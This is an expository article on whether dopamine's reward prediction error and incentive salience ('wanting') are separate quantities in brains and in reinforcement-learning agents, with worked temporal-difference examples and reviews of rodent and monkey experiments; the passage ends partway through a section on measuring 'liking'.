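# Incentive salience and reward prediction error: whether they are separate quantities in brains and in reinforcement-learning agents

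## Prediction errors, learned values and attractive cues

Incentive salience and reward prediction error are rival accounts of what dopamine contributes to reward-seeking behaviour. Dopamine is a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release into many other parts of the brain. On the prediction-error account, a short burst of dopamine activity measures how much better things have just turned out than the animal had learned to expect, and the brain uses it to correct its expectations. On the incentive-salience account, dopamine makes rewards and the things associated with them attractive, so that an animal notices, approaches and works for them. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) argued for incentive salience after reviewing the literature and testing what capacity for reward survives the loss of dopamine. They concluded that dopamine systems mediate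 neither the pleasure of rewards nor learning about them.

Computer scientists use the same prediction error to train reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Neuroscientists disagree about whether one learned quantity both predicts reward and draws behaviour towards it, or whether these are two separate quantities. The same question therefore applies to these programs.

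### A tone, then food

An experimenter plays a tone to a hungry rat and, a few seconds later, drops a pellet into a tray. After enough repetitions, the rat goes to the tray as soon as the tone starts. The tone has become a cue, a stimulus that has been paired with reward.

The rat has evidently learned that food follows the tone, but that knowledge alone does not explain why it runs. After a large meal, the same rat may hear the tone and stay put, and there is no reason to think it has forgotten what the tone means. A full explanation has to cover both what the rat learned and what makes it move, and it is an open question whether a single quantity in the rat's brain accounts for both.

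Psychologists call this kind of learning Pavlovian, after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs came to salivate at a signal that preceded food. In Pavlovian learning the reward comes whatever the animal does, whereas in instrumental learning it depends on an action, such as pressing a lever. The difference matters here because running to the tray early does not bring the pellet. When the cue is a lever sliding out of the wall, some rats approach and gnaw it, although this does not bring the pellet either.

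### Value and prediction error

Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, sets out the standard mathematics. An agent moves through a series of states, which for the rat could be "waiting", "tone" and "after the food". Its policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the reward that the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

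$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

Here r is reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The agent does not know this expectation, so it stores an estimate of it, the learned value V. Temporal-difference learning improves the estimate after every step, by checking it against the reward that arrived and the estimate for the next state:

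$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The reward prediction error, δ, is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the state just left. The learning rate, α, sets how much each error changes the estimated value of the state just left.

Suppose the pellet is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, and the tone comes so unpredictably that the value of waiting for it stays close to 0. Before training, V(tone) is 0. On the first trial the pellet produces an error of 1, and V(tone) rises to 0.5. On the second trial the start of the tone produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The pellet then produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises V(tone) to 0.75. After many trials V(tone) settles at 1, so the tone produces an error of 0.9 and the pellet produces none. If the experimenter then withholds the pellet,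 the error at the moment it was due is −1.

Phasic dopamine activity, a brief burst or dip, follows much the same course, and this resemblance is central to the prediction-error interpretation. Teaching material from Oxford University Press puts the bursts at about 100 milliseconds. It also describes a later refinement, in which an early component of the burst tracks the physical strength of a stimulus, such as the loudness of a tone, and a slightly later component encodes the error. This physical salience need not be related to reward, and it is distinct from incentive salience.

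In the worked example, δ lasts for a single step, whereas V(tone) is still 1 the next morning. The agent computes δ from stored values, uses it to adjust them, and discards it. δ is therefore a temporary signal rather than something the animal has learned, so asking whether a brain stores incentive salience or prediction error compares things of different kinds. The useful comparison is between incentive salience and whatever δ has trained.

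The prediction error and the stored value nearly coincide when an unannounced tone starts. No reward has arrived yet and the state before the tone was worth nothing, so δ is γV(tone). A dopamine burst at the cue is then proportional to the cue's stored value. Anyone who records only that burst cannot tell whether it is an error, a readout of value, or a pull towards the cue whose strength happens to follow value. Much of the difficulty in the debate comes from this overlap.

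### Stored values and values worked out on the spot

Temporal-difference learning is model-free, meaning that the agent relies on values it built up by trial and error and does not need to know which states and rewards follow which actions. A model-based agent learns these relationships and uses them to work out values when it has to choose. According to Jensen, stored values need little computation at the moment of decision but take a lot of experience to build and adapt poorly when the world changes, while planning from a model needs less experience and more computation.

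One agent can store a quantity that another computes when needed. An example is the value of an action, Q(s, a), which is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, a widely used model-free method, stores a number for each action. Another of Jensen's agents stores only state values and computes Q at each choice by looking one step ahead with a small model. An observer who watched both agents behave well in an unchanging maze could not tell them apart.

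An agent that uses the successor representation is a mixed case. It stores how often it can expect to visit each state in future and, separately, the reward in each state, then multiplies the two to get V. Jensen compared such an agent with others in a simulated grid, where after 40 episodes the goal moved and the old goal location began to carry a penalty of 5. Once given the new rewards, the successor agent and the model-based agent adapted quickly. The temporal-difference agent had no mechanism for doing so and had to relearn. Tests like this, which change what something is worth without letting the agent relearn its value by experience, are the main way to tell from behaviour whether an agent reads a stored value or computes one.

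### Critic and actor

Many agents split the work between a critic, which estimates value, and an actor, which selects actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the arrangement to a 1983 program that learned to balance a pole. The critic learns V by the temporal-difference rule above. The actor has its own parameters, θ, and adjusts them with the same error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_a\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

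The prediction error δ updates both the learned values and the action preferences. A positive δ makes the action just taken more likely in that state, and a negative δ makes it less likely.

The two stores do not hold the same information. What δ estimates, from the actor's side, is the advantage of an action, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, defines as

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

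or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. In an idealised version of the tone experiment, where the pellet reaches the rat whatever it does, every action has the same Q and every advantage is 0. The critic ends with a high value for the tone, and the actor has no lasting reason to prefer one action to another. (Early in training it may still acquire an arbitrary preference, because the first pellets produce positive errors that strengthen whatever the rat happened to be doing.) A high V therefore does not guarantee any particular pull on behaviour. The reverse also holds: an agent choosing between a bad option and a terrible one can have a strong preference in a state of very low value. Real rats approach cues that earn them nothing, and do so consistently, which is one reason to suspect that their attraction to cues needs something more than a standard actor.

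### "Wanting" and "liking"

Incentive salience is the property that makes a cue or a reward attract attention, approach and effort. Its proponents call it "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from the ordinary sense of the word. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, separate it from desire that involves explicit goals or expectations about outcomes. They cite crack cocaine addicts who scrabble after white granules they know are not cocaine.

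"Liking" is the pleasure of receiving a reward. Researchers measure it in animals by facial reactions. Sweet tastes draw lip-licking and rhythmic tongue movements from human infants, apes and rats, and bitter tastes draw gapes. "Liking" and "wanting" usually go together, but Berridge and colleagues report that suppressing dopamine reduces "wanting" without changing "liking". *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Rolls' theory that the two don't need separate foundations, because a single specification of something as a goal produces both the motivation to get it and the emotion on getting it.

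Researchers measure a cue's incentive salience through three kinds of behaviour. An animal may approach the cue itself. It may work harder, when the cue is present, at a response it learned separately (Pavlovian-instrumental transfer). Or it may learn a new response whose only result is the appearance of the cue (conditioned reinforcement). Berridge and colleagues regard conditioned reinforcement as the weakest evidence, because a simple stimulus-response habit might produce it without incentive salience. The same caution applies to artificial agents, where a critic's value estimates can reinforce actions that merely lead to a cue.

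### Four possible relations

*A computational substrate for incentive salience* (McClure, Daw and Montague, 2003) proposed that incentive salience is the stored value itself, the expected future reward. In this model, δ trains V, and V makes a cue attractive. δ also biases the choice of action directly, so a transient signal provides some of the motivation. Berridge (2023) notes that desires match predictions of gain so closely that some define desire as the prediction. He rejects this definition, arguing that incentive salience can create desires for outcomes that the individual remembers as bad and predicts will be bad.

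The brain may instead adjust a cue's stored value to the animal's present state before that value affects behaviour. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes incentive salience as "generated afresh each time the stimulus is re-encountered". The model adds a gain factor, κ, for states such as hunger, thirst and the effect of a drug. A κ above 1 makes the cue more attractive, and a κ below 1 makes it less so. If the animal's state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and the model reduces to ordinary temporal-difference learning. The two proposals then make the same predictions, so an experiment can distinguish them only if it changes the animal's state.

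Alternatively, the same prediction error may train a second store. The clearest example is the actor in an actor-critic agent, though a store that attaches attraction to cues instead of actions would also fit.

Finally, a different learning system may make cues attractive. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this view in their text, though less clearly in their equations. They presume that three separable processes run in parallel: stored habits, model-based expectations, and a Pavlovian process that learns associations between a cue and its particular reward and feeds incentive salience. This account differs from a scaled V in what is stored. Suppose one tone predicts water and another predicts food, each with a learned value of 1. If the rat has kept only those two numbers, thirst cannot make only the water tone more attractive, because the number 1 does not identify the reward it came from.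 For thirst to have that selective effect, the rat also needs some record of which reward goes with which cue.

| Incentive salience is… | What the agent stores | Can the cue's pull change without new learning? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| the learned value | V | No | McClure and colleagues |
| the learned value, adjusted to present state | V, with κ supplied at the time | Yes | the equations of Zhang and colleagues |
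| a second store trained by δ | V and a separate set of weights | No, unless a gain acts on the weights | the actor in an actor-critic agent |
| the product of another learning system | associations between cues and particular rewards | Yes, and for one reward at a time | the parallel Pavlovian process in Zhang and colleagues |

### Signals, causes and stores

Research on what dopamine does addresses three different questions. The first is what dopamine signals, which researchers study by recording its activity and finding what that activity correlates with. The second is what dopamine causes, which they test by intervening, for example by blocking its receptors or stimulating the neurons that release it. The third is what an animal or agent stores between one encounter with a cue and the next.

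The two camps began with different questions. As McClure and colleagues point out, the prediction-error models came from recordings of single neurons, while the motivational accounts came largely from experiments in which drugs and lesions left animals less able to pursue rewards. These findings need not conflict, because a signal can carry a prediction error and also energise behaviour when it reaches its targets. According to the textbook material from Oxford University Press, there is no simple way to reconcile the two theories, and the kinds of experiment used to test each theory also frame it.

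Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, summarise a common line of reasoning in which the phasic dopamine signal contains information about the amount of reward, this transfers to the cue, and the cue then motivates behaviour. The first step is about a signal, the second about what is stored, and the third about what causes behaviour, so each needs its own evidence. Even a complete description of the signal would not establish what is stored. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, judges the dopamine error signal compatible with both model-free and model-based learning, which store quite different things.

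Interventions have a similar limit. If a drug that blocks dopamine stops a trained rat from running towards a cue, the drug may have erased what the rat learned or prevented it from acting on what it still knows. Researchers also disagree about whether learning to approach the food depends on dopamine. The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* cites dopamine manipulations that impair learning to approach a cue but not learning to approach the food. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports that one type of dopamine receptor matters for learning both.

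The third question can be easier to answer for an artificial agent, because a programmer can read every stored number and use the agent's design to identify which ones are value estimates. But a network trained without a separate critic may have no number labeled as a value estimate, so researchers have to test experimentally whether it has learned something equivalent, as they do in rats.

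## The case that dopamine signals a reward prediction error

If dopamine activity carries δ, it should change over training as δ did in the tone-and-pellet example. The burst at the reward should fade, the burst at the cue should grow, and activity should dip when an expected reward fails to arrive. A slightly longer version of the example adds a prediction about the time between cue and reward.

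### The error over ten trials

The pellet is again worth 1, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, but the tone now lasts two time steps and the agent stores a separate value for each half. The tone comes without warning, so the value of waiting for it stays at 0. Each trial then has three errors:

$$\delta_{\text{start}} = \gamma V(\text{first half})$$

$$\delta_{\text{midway}} = \gamma V(\text{second half}) - V(\text{first half})$$

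$$\delta_{\text{pellet}} = 1 - V(\text{second half})$$

On trial 1 both values are 0, and the only error occurs when the pellet arrives. This error raises V(second half) to 0.5. On trial 2 the transition from the first half of the tone to the second therefore produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which raises V(first half) to 0.225. The start of the tone first produces an error on trial 3, of 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.20.

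| Trial | δ when the tone starts | δ midway through the tone | δ at the pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| after many | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

With training, the error shrinks at the pellet and moves back through the tone to its start. It moves no earlier because nothing predicts the tone.

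If the experimenter now withholds the pellet, the error of −1 lowers V(second half) to 0.5. The start of the tone still produces an error of 0.81 on the next trial, because the missing pellet has not yet affected V(first half). This error first drops on the third unrewarded trial, to 0.61. A pellet that arrives without a tone produces an error of 1, however well trained the animal is.

### Recordings that match

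Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) described how dopamine neurons in the macaque midbrain respond to rewards and the cues that predict them. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fired more when an unexpected reward or a reward-predicting cue appeared. These neurons fired at their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and less when an expected reward failed to arrive. Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that the brain runs a form of temporal-difference learning, with dopamine as its error signal.

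Other laboratories have since found the pattern in other species and tasks, and with other ways of measuring dopamine. But dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the brain behave differently, and the activity of many does not resemble δ at all. Dudhabhate and Costa locate the clearest examples in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain. Most of the current dispute concerns that pathway.

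A neuron that simply responded to anything an animal had met together with food would pass part of the test above. Blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered in rats, is more demanding. An animal first learns that cue A predicts food. The experimenter then presents A together with a new cue, X, followed by the same food, and the animal learns little about X even though food follows it every time. Prediction-error models explain this by adding together the predictions of all the cues present. Leaving out the discounting, the error when the food arrives is

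$$\delta = r - [V(A) + V(X)] = 1 - (1 + 0) = 0$$

and so X gains nothing. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, reports that dopamine neurons behave accordingly. When the experimenters presented X and gave no food, the neurons did not react to the absence, even after extensive pairing of X with food. When food did follow X, they fired.

The same review describes a second strict test, conditioned inhibition. The experimenter presents A together with another cue, I, and gives no food, so the animal learns that cue I cancels A's prediction of food. In the model, V(I) goes to −1 and the two cues together predict 0. Withholding food then gives an error of 0, and delivering it gives an error of 1. The neurons showed no dip when food was withheld and a strong burst when it was delivered. A simple count of how often a cue has accompanied food cannot produce these results, so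 they are much better evidence that the neurons signal an error than the original pattern is.

### Restoring learning that blocking prevents

A close correlation still does not show that the brain learns from the signal. If it does, an artificial burst of dopamine activity when δ would be 0 should produce learning that would not otherwise occur. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested this in rats in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013). They used optogenetics, in which a virus delivers a gene that makes chosen neurons respond to light from an implanted optical fibre.

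Over 14 or 15 daily sessions, the rats first learned that a 30-second sound meant they could get sucrose by entering a port. For the next four days, a lamp flashed along with the sound, and the sucrose stayed the same. Without any stimulation, this procedure produced blocking. When the lamp later flashed alone, these rats spent less time in the port than rats trained with the lamp and an unfamiliar sound together.

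In the main experiment, every rat went through the blocking procedure. One group received a one-second train of stimulation to the dopamine neurons each time sucrose arrived during the four days with the lamp. A second group received the same stimulation between trials. A third received the light through the fibre when sucrose arrived but lacked the genetic modification that makes the neurons respond to it. A day later, with no stimulation and no sucrose, the first group responded more to the lamp than either control group did (p = 0.005 and p < 0.001). The difference was clear only on the first of three test trials. Averaged over all three, the effect of group fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

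The extinction experiments gave stronger results. Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sucrose with water, and later omitted it altogether, and stimulated the dopamine neurons for three seconds when the sucrose was due. On the prediction-error account, the artificial burst should offset the negative error and slow the decline in responding. The stimulated rats visited the port more than the controls, though less than they had before extinction began. Some of the difference remained the next day, when there was no stimulation. After complete omission, the previously stimulated rats still spent more time in the port that day and reached it faster.

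The stimulation might instead have undone the blocking by making the sucrose better, since an improved reward would itself be a surprise, whatever dopamine normally signals. Steinberg and colleagues tested this by pairing stimulation with one of two flavours of sucrose that rats liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which makes this explanation less likely, although the same rats would poke their noses into a hole to obtain the stimulation alone, so it was reinforcing by itself. Work in monkeys is consistent with the teaching interpretation. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, reports that monkeys came to prefer a picture followed by juice and dopamine stimulation over a picture followed by juice alone. The preference took 20 to 25 repetitions to develop, and the monkeys' dopamine neurons also came to respond more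 strongly to the preferred picture.

Because the rats' behaviour changed a day after the stimulation had ended, the stimulation must have altered something stored. But Steinberg and colleagues measured time at the sucrose port, not approach to the lamp, so they could not tell whether the lamp had become attractive in its own right or had only come to signal sucrose. The stimulation was also unnaturally long, lasting a second or more, whereas the natural burst lasts 100 or 200 milliseconds according to the 2019 review.

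### The burst at the cue

Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons when the reward was delivered. The burst at the cue is harder to interpret, because neuroscientists often describe it as the cue's value, whereas temporal-difference theory requires it to be a prediction error. If so, it should teach the animal about whatever came before the cue.

Second-order conditioning can test this. A rat first learns that cue A predicts food. A new cue, C, is then followed by A without food, and the rat normally begins to respond to C too. In the model, the start of A produces an error of γV(A), which raises V(C). *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, a 2021 review, describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers used light to inhibit dopamine neurons at the transition from C to A. The rats then responded less to C.

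This result alone does not decide the matter. If the burst were instead the brain's prediction of food, silencing it would remove V(A) from the calculation, and C would again have nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore put the same 16 rats through blocking as well, silencing the burst at the start of A while A and a new cue, X, together preceded food. The two interpretations now make different predictions:

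- If the burst is an error, the prediction stored for A survives the inhibition. The food is still expected, and A still blocks learning about X.
- If the burst is the prediction, A no longer predicts anything while the neurons are silent. The food comes as a surprise, and the rat learns about X.

Blocking was intact, since the rats responded no more to X than to a comparison cue trained the same way but with the inhibition delivered between trials. Together the results favour the view that dopamine signals an error. They also fit the distinction between a passing signal and a stored quantity, because silencing the signal for 2.5 seconds did not disrupt the rats' expectation of food.

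The rats went to the food port just as readily on trials with inhibition, but this does not show that the burst at a cue has no motivational role, because going to the food port may not depend on dopamine. If the rats had been gnawing at a lever that served as the cue, silencing the burst might have stopped them. The experiment rules out only the idea that the burst is the prediction against which the brain compares the food, and incentive salience does not depend on that idea.

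### Learning without value

If dopamine bursts trained only V, they would teach an animal that a cue is good but not what it leads to. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) tested whether artificial dopamine bursts produce this kind of learning by measuring two behaviours. The first was time spent at the food port during the cue, which reflects a specific expectation of food and drops when the food loses its value. The second was conditioned reinforcement, here pressing a lever that only switched the cue on. This pressing normally continues after the food loses its value, so Sharpe and colleagues took it as a measure of stored value.

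In Sharpe and colleagues' first experiment, rats learned that one neutral cue, A, came before another, X. On the second day, A was accompanied by a new cue, C, on eight trials and by another new cue, D, on eight others. Because A already predicted X, the rats would normally learn nothing about C or D. The researchers used light to stimulate dopamine neurons at the start of X on the trials with C, but between trials for D. They then taught the rats that X meant food, and tested C and D. The rats spent more time at the food port during C than during D, so the stimulation had evidently allowed them to learn that C leads to X. But they pressed a lever no more for C than for D, and no more than rats without the light-sensitive gene did. They did press for X, which had directly preceded food.

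Eight stimulated trials may be too few to build up much value. The second experiment used twelve and tested the two accounts against each other. When rats experience one neutral cue followed by another very many times, food-seeking later transfers less strongly to the first cue. Sharpe and colleagues reproduced this decline with 48 pairings instead of the usual 12. They also stimulated dopamine during 12 pairings, which should reduce responding, as overtraining does, if dopamine strengthens associations, but increase it if dopamine adds value. The stimulation reduced responding. A third experiment used rewards and gave the rats 280 trials in which a light preceded dopamine stimulation. The rats learned a difficult discrimination faster, but again did not press more for the light.

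These findings count against the proposal by McClure and colleagues that stored value is incentive salience. If it were correct, each burst should have raised V for the preceding cue and so made the cue more attractive, and conditioned reinforcement is one of the standard measures of attraction. But the crucial results are failures to find a difference, in groups of 8, 14 and 6 rats, and Berridge and colleagues doubt that conditioned reinforcement measures incentive salience well. The same rats also worked to receive the stimulation directly. Sharpe and colleagues note that other researchers have produced conditioned reinforcement by repeatedly pairing a cue with dopamine stimulation and no other event, and conclude that a burst's effect depends on its length and context, and that dopamine can support value learning in other circumstances.

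### Errors about things other than value

One way to explain these results is to extend the prediction error beyond value to features such as flavour. Suppose a rat expects a chocolate-flavoured drop and gets a vanilla one that it likes equally. The value error is 1 − 1 = 0. Separate errors for each flavour would be −1 for chocolate and +1 for vanilla, and the rat could use them to learn which flavour to expect. Dudhabhate and Costa cite several findings that dopamine neurons respond to such changes between rewards of similar magnitude. A single burst could not signal both errors, and some researchers have proposed that different dopamine neurons carry errors for different predictions in parallel.

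Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, tested whether dopamine signals prediction errors even when no reward is involved. They recorded dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, and again while the rats learned that one of the cues predicted a reward. Release in both regions tracked errors in predicting the neutral cue as well as errors in predicting the reward. This finding complements the stimulation experiments because the rats released the dopamine naturally.

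Kahnt and Schoenbaum review work of this kind in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025). They contrast the error in temporal-difference models, which concerns only value, with learning about associative information beyond value. The contrast matters for incentive salience because a value error trains a single number for each cue, whereas a richer error could train a record of which reward goes with which cue. Any selective effect of thirst depends on that record.

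Dopamine in a different region may signal errors in predicting the animal's own actions. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, also from 2025, describes experiments in which mice chose between actions according to a sound. Movement-related dopamine in the tail of the striatum reflected how unexpected an action was, and made the mouse more likely to repeat whatever action it had taken after that sound. In simulations and experiments, this signal could not support learning about reward by itself, but alongside a reward prediction error it helped to stabilise the learned response. An animal could therefore keep responding to a cue out of repetition, without a high V or any attraction to the cue.

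### Working backwards from the reward

A more radical challenge is the claim that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens does not carry a temporal-difference error at all. In temporal-difference learning, an animal that meets a cue predicts what will follow. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals instead look back for a cause after something important happens. They call their model ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

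The model first measures how strongly the memory of a cue is present when rewards arrive, and subtracts how strongly it is present in general. A cue that comes before rewards more often than chance therefore scores above 0. The model then turns this backward-looking association into a forecast by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = p(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}$$

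If a tone comes before 90% of rewards, the predicted probability of reward after a tone is 0.9 when tones and rewards are equally common, and 0.3 when tones are three times as common as rewards. Dopamine, in this account, signals that an event is a "meaningful causal target", one whose own causes the animal should learn. Because the model reproduces the classic findings, including blocking and the way dopamine responses vary with the size and probability of reward, Jeong and colleagues looked for situations in which its predictions differ from those of the reward prediction error model. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice in eleven tests.

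In the first test, mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received drops of sucrose at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. δ should start high, when sucrose is most surprising, and decline a little as the mice come to expect it in that place. Instead, the dopamine response rose with experience in every animal. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were unlikely to be learning only gradually that sucrose is good. The second test used the same data. A drop that comes sooner than expected should produce a larger error than one that comes late, but dopamine responses were larger after longer waits.

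Some of the later tests concern cues:

- When Jeong and colleagues lengthened the delay between a tone and its reward from 3 to 9 seconds, the mice adjusted their licking but the dopamine response to the tone did not significantly change. Discounting should have reduced it.
- After the reward stopped coming altogether, the mice stopped licking in anticipation well before the dopamine response to the tone disappeared.
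- The response did not pass gradually backwards from reward to cue, as it does in the table above. Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift earlier in 2022, and Jeong and colleagues discuss possible reasons for the discrepancy.
- In a sequence of two cues and a reward, inhibiting dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward should have prevented learning about the first. All the mice learned.

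Jeong and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out every temporal-difference model, because the theory does not specify how an animal divides its experience into states. They regard this as a fault in the theory, since a researcher who can choose the states freely can fit almost any result. Defenders of the theory have responded by choosing the states more carefully.

### Cued and uncued extra rewards

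Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed a task to test the two models against each other. They trained thirty mice to expect water 75% of the time after an odour, A. One group then began to receive extra water, without a cue, on trials that had previously been blank. Another group received the same amount of extra water, but after a different odour, C.

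A common measure of contingency, the probability of reward with the cue minus the probability without it, fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups. But only unannounced water reduced anticipatory licking after odour A. The dopamine response to A fell substantially in the group given unannounced water (eight mice recorded) and only a little in the group given announced water (five mice recorded).

Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference if the time between trials has a value too. The error when odour A arrives is

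$$\delta = \gamma V(A) - V(\text{just before } A)$$

Suppose V(A) is 1 and γ is 0.9. If there is no reward between trials, the error is 0.9. If water sometimes comes unannounced, the value of waiting might rise to 0.3, and the error would fall to 0.6 even though A predicts the same thing as before. When odour C announces the extra water, the value of waiting rises less because the mice must still go through C and a delay before they drink.

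The model's success depended on which states it used. A model with no states between trials predicted no change in either group, and one that timed the interval perfectly predicted a similar drop in both. The best version assumed the mouse had a belief about whether the next trial was still far off or about to begin, which became steadily more confident as time passed. Qian and colleagues also found that similar states could form without anyone designing them, which seems to answer Jeong and colleagues' complaint about the freedom to choose states. They trained small recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, using only the odours, the rewards and the temporal-difference error. The networks formed these states and reproduced the results. ANCCR failed to produce the observed pattern at any of 21,000 combinations of settings.

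Two papers from early 2026 support the retrospective account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, from January, argues that Qian and colleagues' conclusion is premature. When several cues precede the same reward, animals may treat them as partly equivalent. Every reward in the announced condition followed some odour, so a general association between odours and water would survive and protect the specific association between odour A and water. Unannounced water would weaken both associations. With this addition, a retrospective model can account for the difference between the groups.

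Each side has defended its model by adding a testable assumption about how mice represent events. If the belief-state model is right, shortening the delay between odour C and its water should make the response to A fall further. If generalisation protects the response to A, that protection should presumably weaken when C is followed by a different kind of reward.

The February paper, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, raises a problem that is harder to fix by redefining states. Mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, in proportion to the interval, so at ten times the spacing they would need about a tenth as many rewards. ANCCR implies this because both parts of its Bayes calculation must cover the same stretch of past experience. An association that changes only at rewards must therefore change more at each one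 when rewards are rare. In standard temporal-difference learning, the learning rate α is a fixed number. One could make α depend on the spacing, and Qian and colleagues had already suggested that such flexibility might improve their simpler models, but the basic theory gives no reason for that dependence.

Dudhabhate and Costa (May 2026) think the field is probably moving to a new paradigm in which temporal-difference theory is either much improved or abandoned. The evidence that dopamine helps animals learn is stronger than the evidence that it carries the temporal-difference error, δ. Stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of reward changes later behaviour, but this could happen whether the brain computes δ, computes a richer error or searches for causes.

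### Why a burst at the cue fits both accounts

Resolving these disputes among learning theorists would not show whether dopamine also makes cues attractive. The error at an unannounced cue is γV, so with γ = 0.9, cues with learned values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 produce errors of 0.18, 0.45 and 0.9. An attraction proportional to learned value would have the same ratios, so more precise recordings would not show which of the two a neuron carried. Distinguishing them requires an experiment in which the error and the attraction are not proportional to each other.

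A cue's value and the prediction error at its arrival differ when something else predicts the cue. At the end of training with the two-part tone, the second half has a value of 1, but its arrival produces an error of 0. A signal that reported value would be high there. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, the unannounced water similarly lowers the error at odour A without changing the reward that A predicts. The dopamine response fell, so it behaved like an error rather than a measure of A's value.

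But the mice also licked less after A, so their behaviour followed the error rather than staying constant with the reward probability. Qian and colleagues suggest that the dopamine error may itself drive some of the licking. If so, the same burst would fit the equation for δ and also supply part of the motivation, and a recording could confirm the fit without showing whether the burst motivates the animal. Gradual increases in dopamine as an animal nears a reward have led some researchers to a similar idea. However, in the experiments of Jeong and colleagues, the response to the cue had already peaked by the time the mice began to lick in anticipation, so a burst at the cue is evidently not enough to produce licking.

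*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, a 2024 paper that favours another account of learning, identifies a more general gap. Models descended from the early prediction-error theories specify how a learned quantity changes but not how it produces behaviour.

Steinberg and colleagues left open whether dopamine at a cue is an error passed back from the reward, a source of the cue's desirability, or both. They recommended procedures that separately measure what a cue predicts and how much the animal wants the cue, such as comparing rats that approach a lever with rats that go straight to the food.

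## The case that dopamine makes cues wanted

The incentive-salience hypothesis grew out of a dispute about pleasure. Rats work less for food after a drug blocks their dopamine receptors, and the psychologist Roy Wise and his colleagues took this to mean that the rats no longer enjoyed food. Wise later withdrew the claim, but Berridge and Robinson found it still widespread in 1998, among neuroscientists as well as journalists. They objected that pursuit is a poor measure of pleasure. A rat might stop working because the food has become less pleasant, but it might also have lost the expectation of food, the ability to move normally, or whatever makes food and its cues attractive. They proposed that dopamine supplies this attraction, and tried to show that the other capacities survive without dopamine.

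### An attraction that comes and goes

On this hypothesis, dopamine acts on the brain's representation of a stimulus. The tone brings food to mind, and dopamine makes both the tone and the food attractive, so the rat approaches the tone's source and works for the food. This motivation lasts roughly as long as the cue does. Two rats can expect the same pellet, with V(tone) at 1, and still differ in how strongly the tone motivates them. Raising or lowering dopamine while the tone is on should strengthen or weaken the motivation without any new training or forgetting.

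This simple version does not easily explain an old finding. Rats on a dopamine-blocking drug often start a session working at a normal rate and then slow down, much as they would if the food had stopped coming. If dopamine only made cues attractive at the moment they appeared, the rats should be slow from the start. To fit these results, proponents of incentive salience added a second step, in which dopamine also refreshes a cue's attractiveness each time the reward arrives. They concede that they added it after the fact. The seond step also brings the hypothesis closer to its rival. If dopamine changes something when the reward arrives, and that change affects behaviour when the cue next appears, then the brain must have stored it, and this process is hard to distinguish from learning.

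### Separate measures of "liking" and "wanting"

To measure "liking", researchers run a solution into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, film its face and play the film in slow motion to count its facial reactions. The rat does not have to approach or press anything, so the count should not fall merely because the rat has lost interest in seeking food. The measure does not depend on whether the rat feels anything, and Berridge and Robinson do not think reward has to be conscious.

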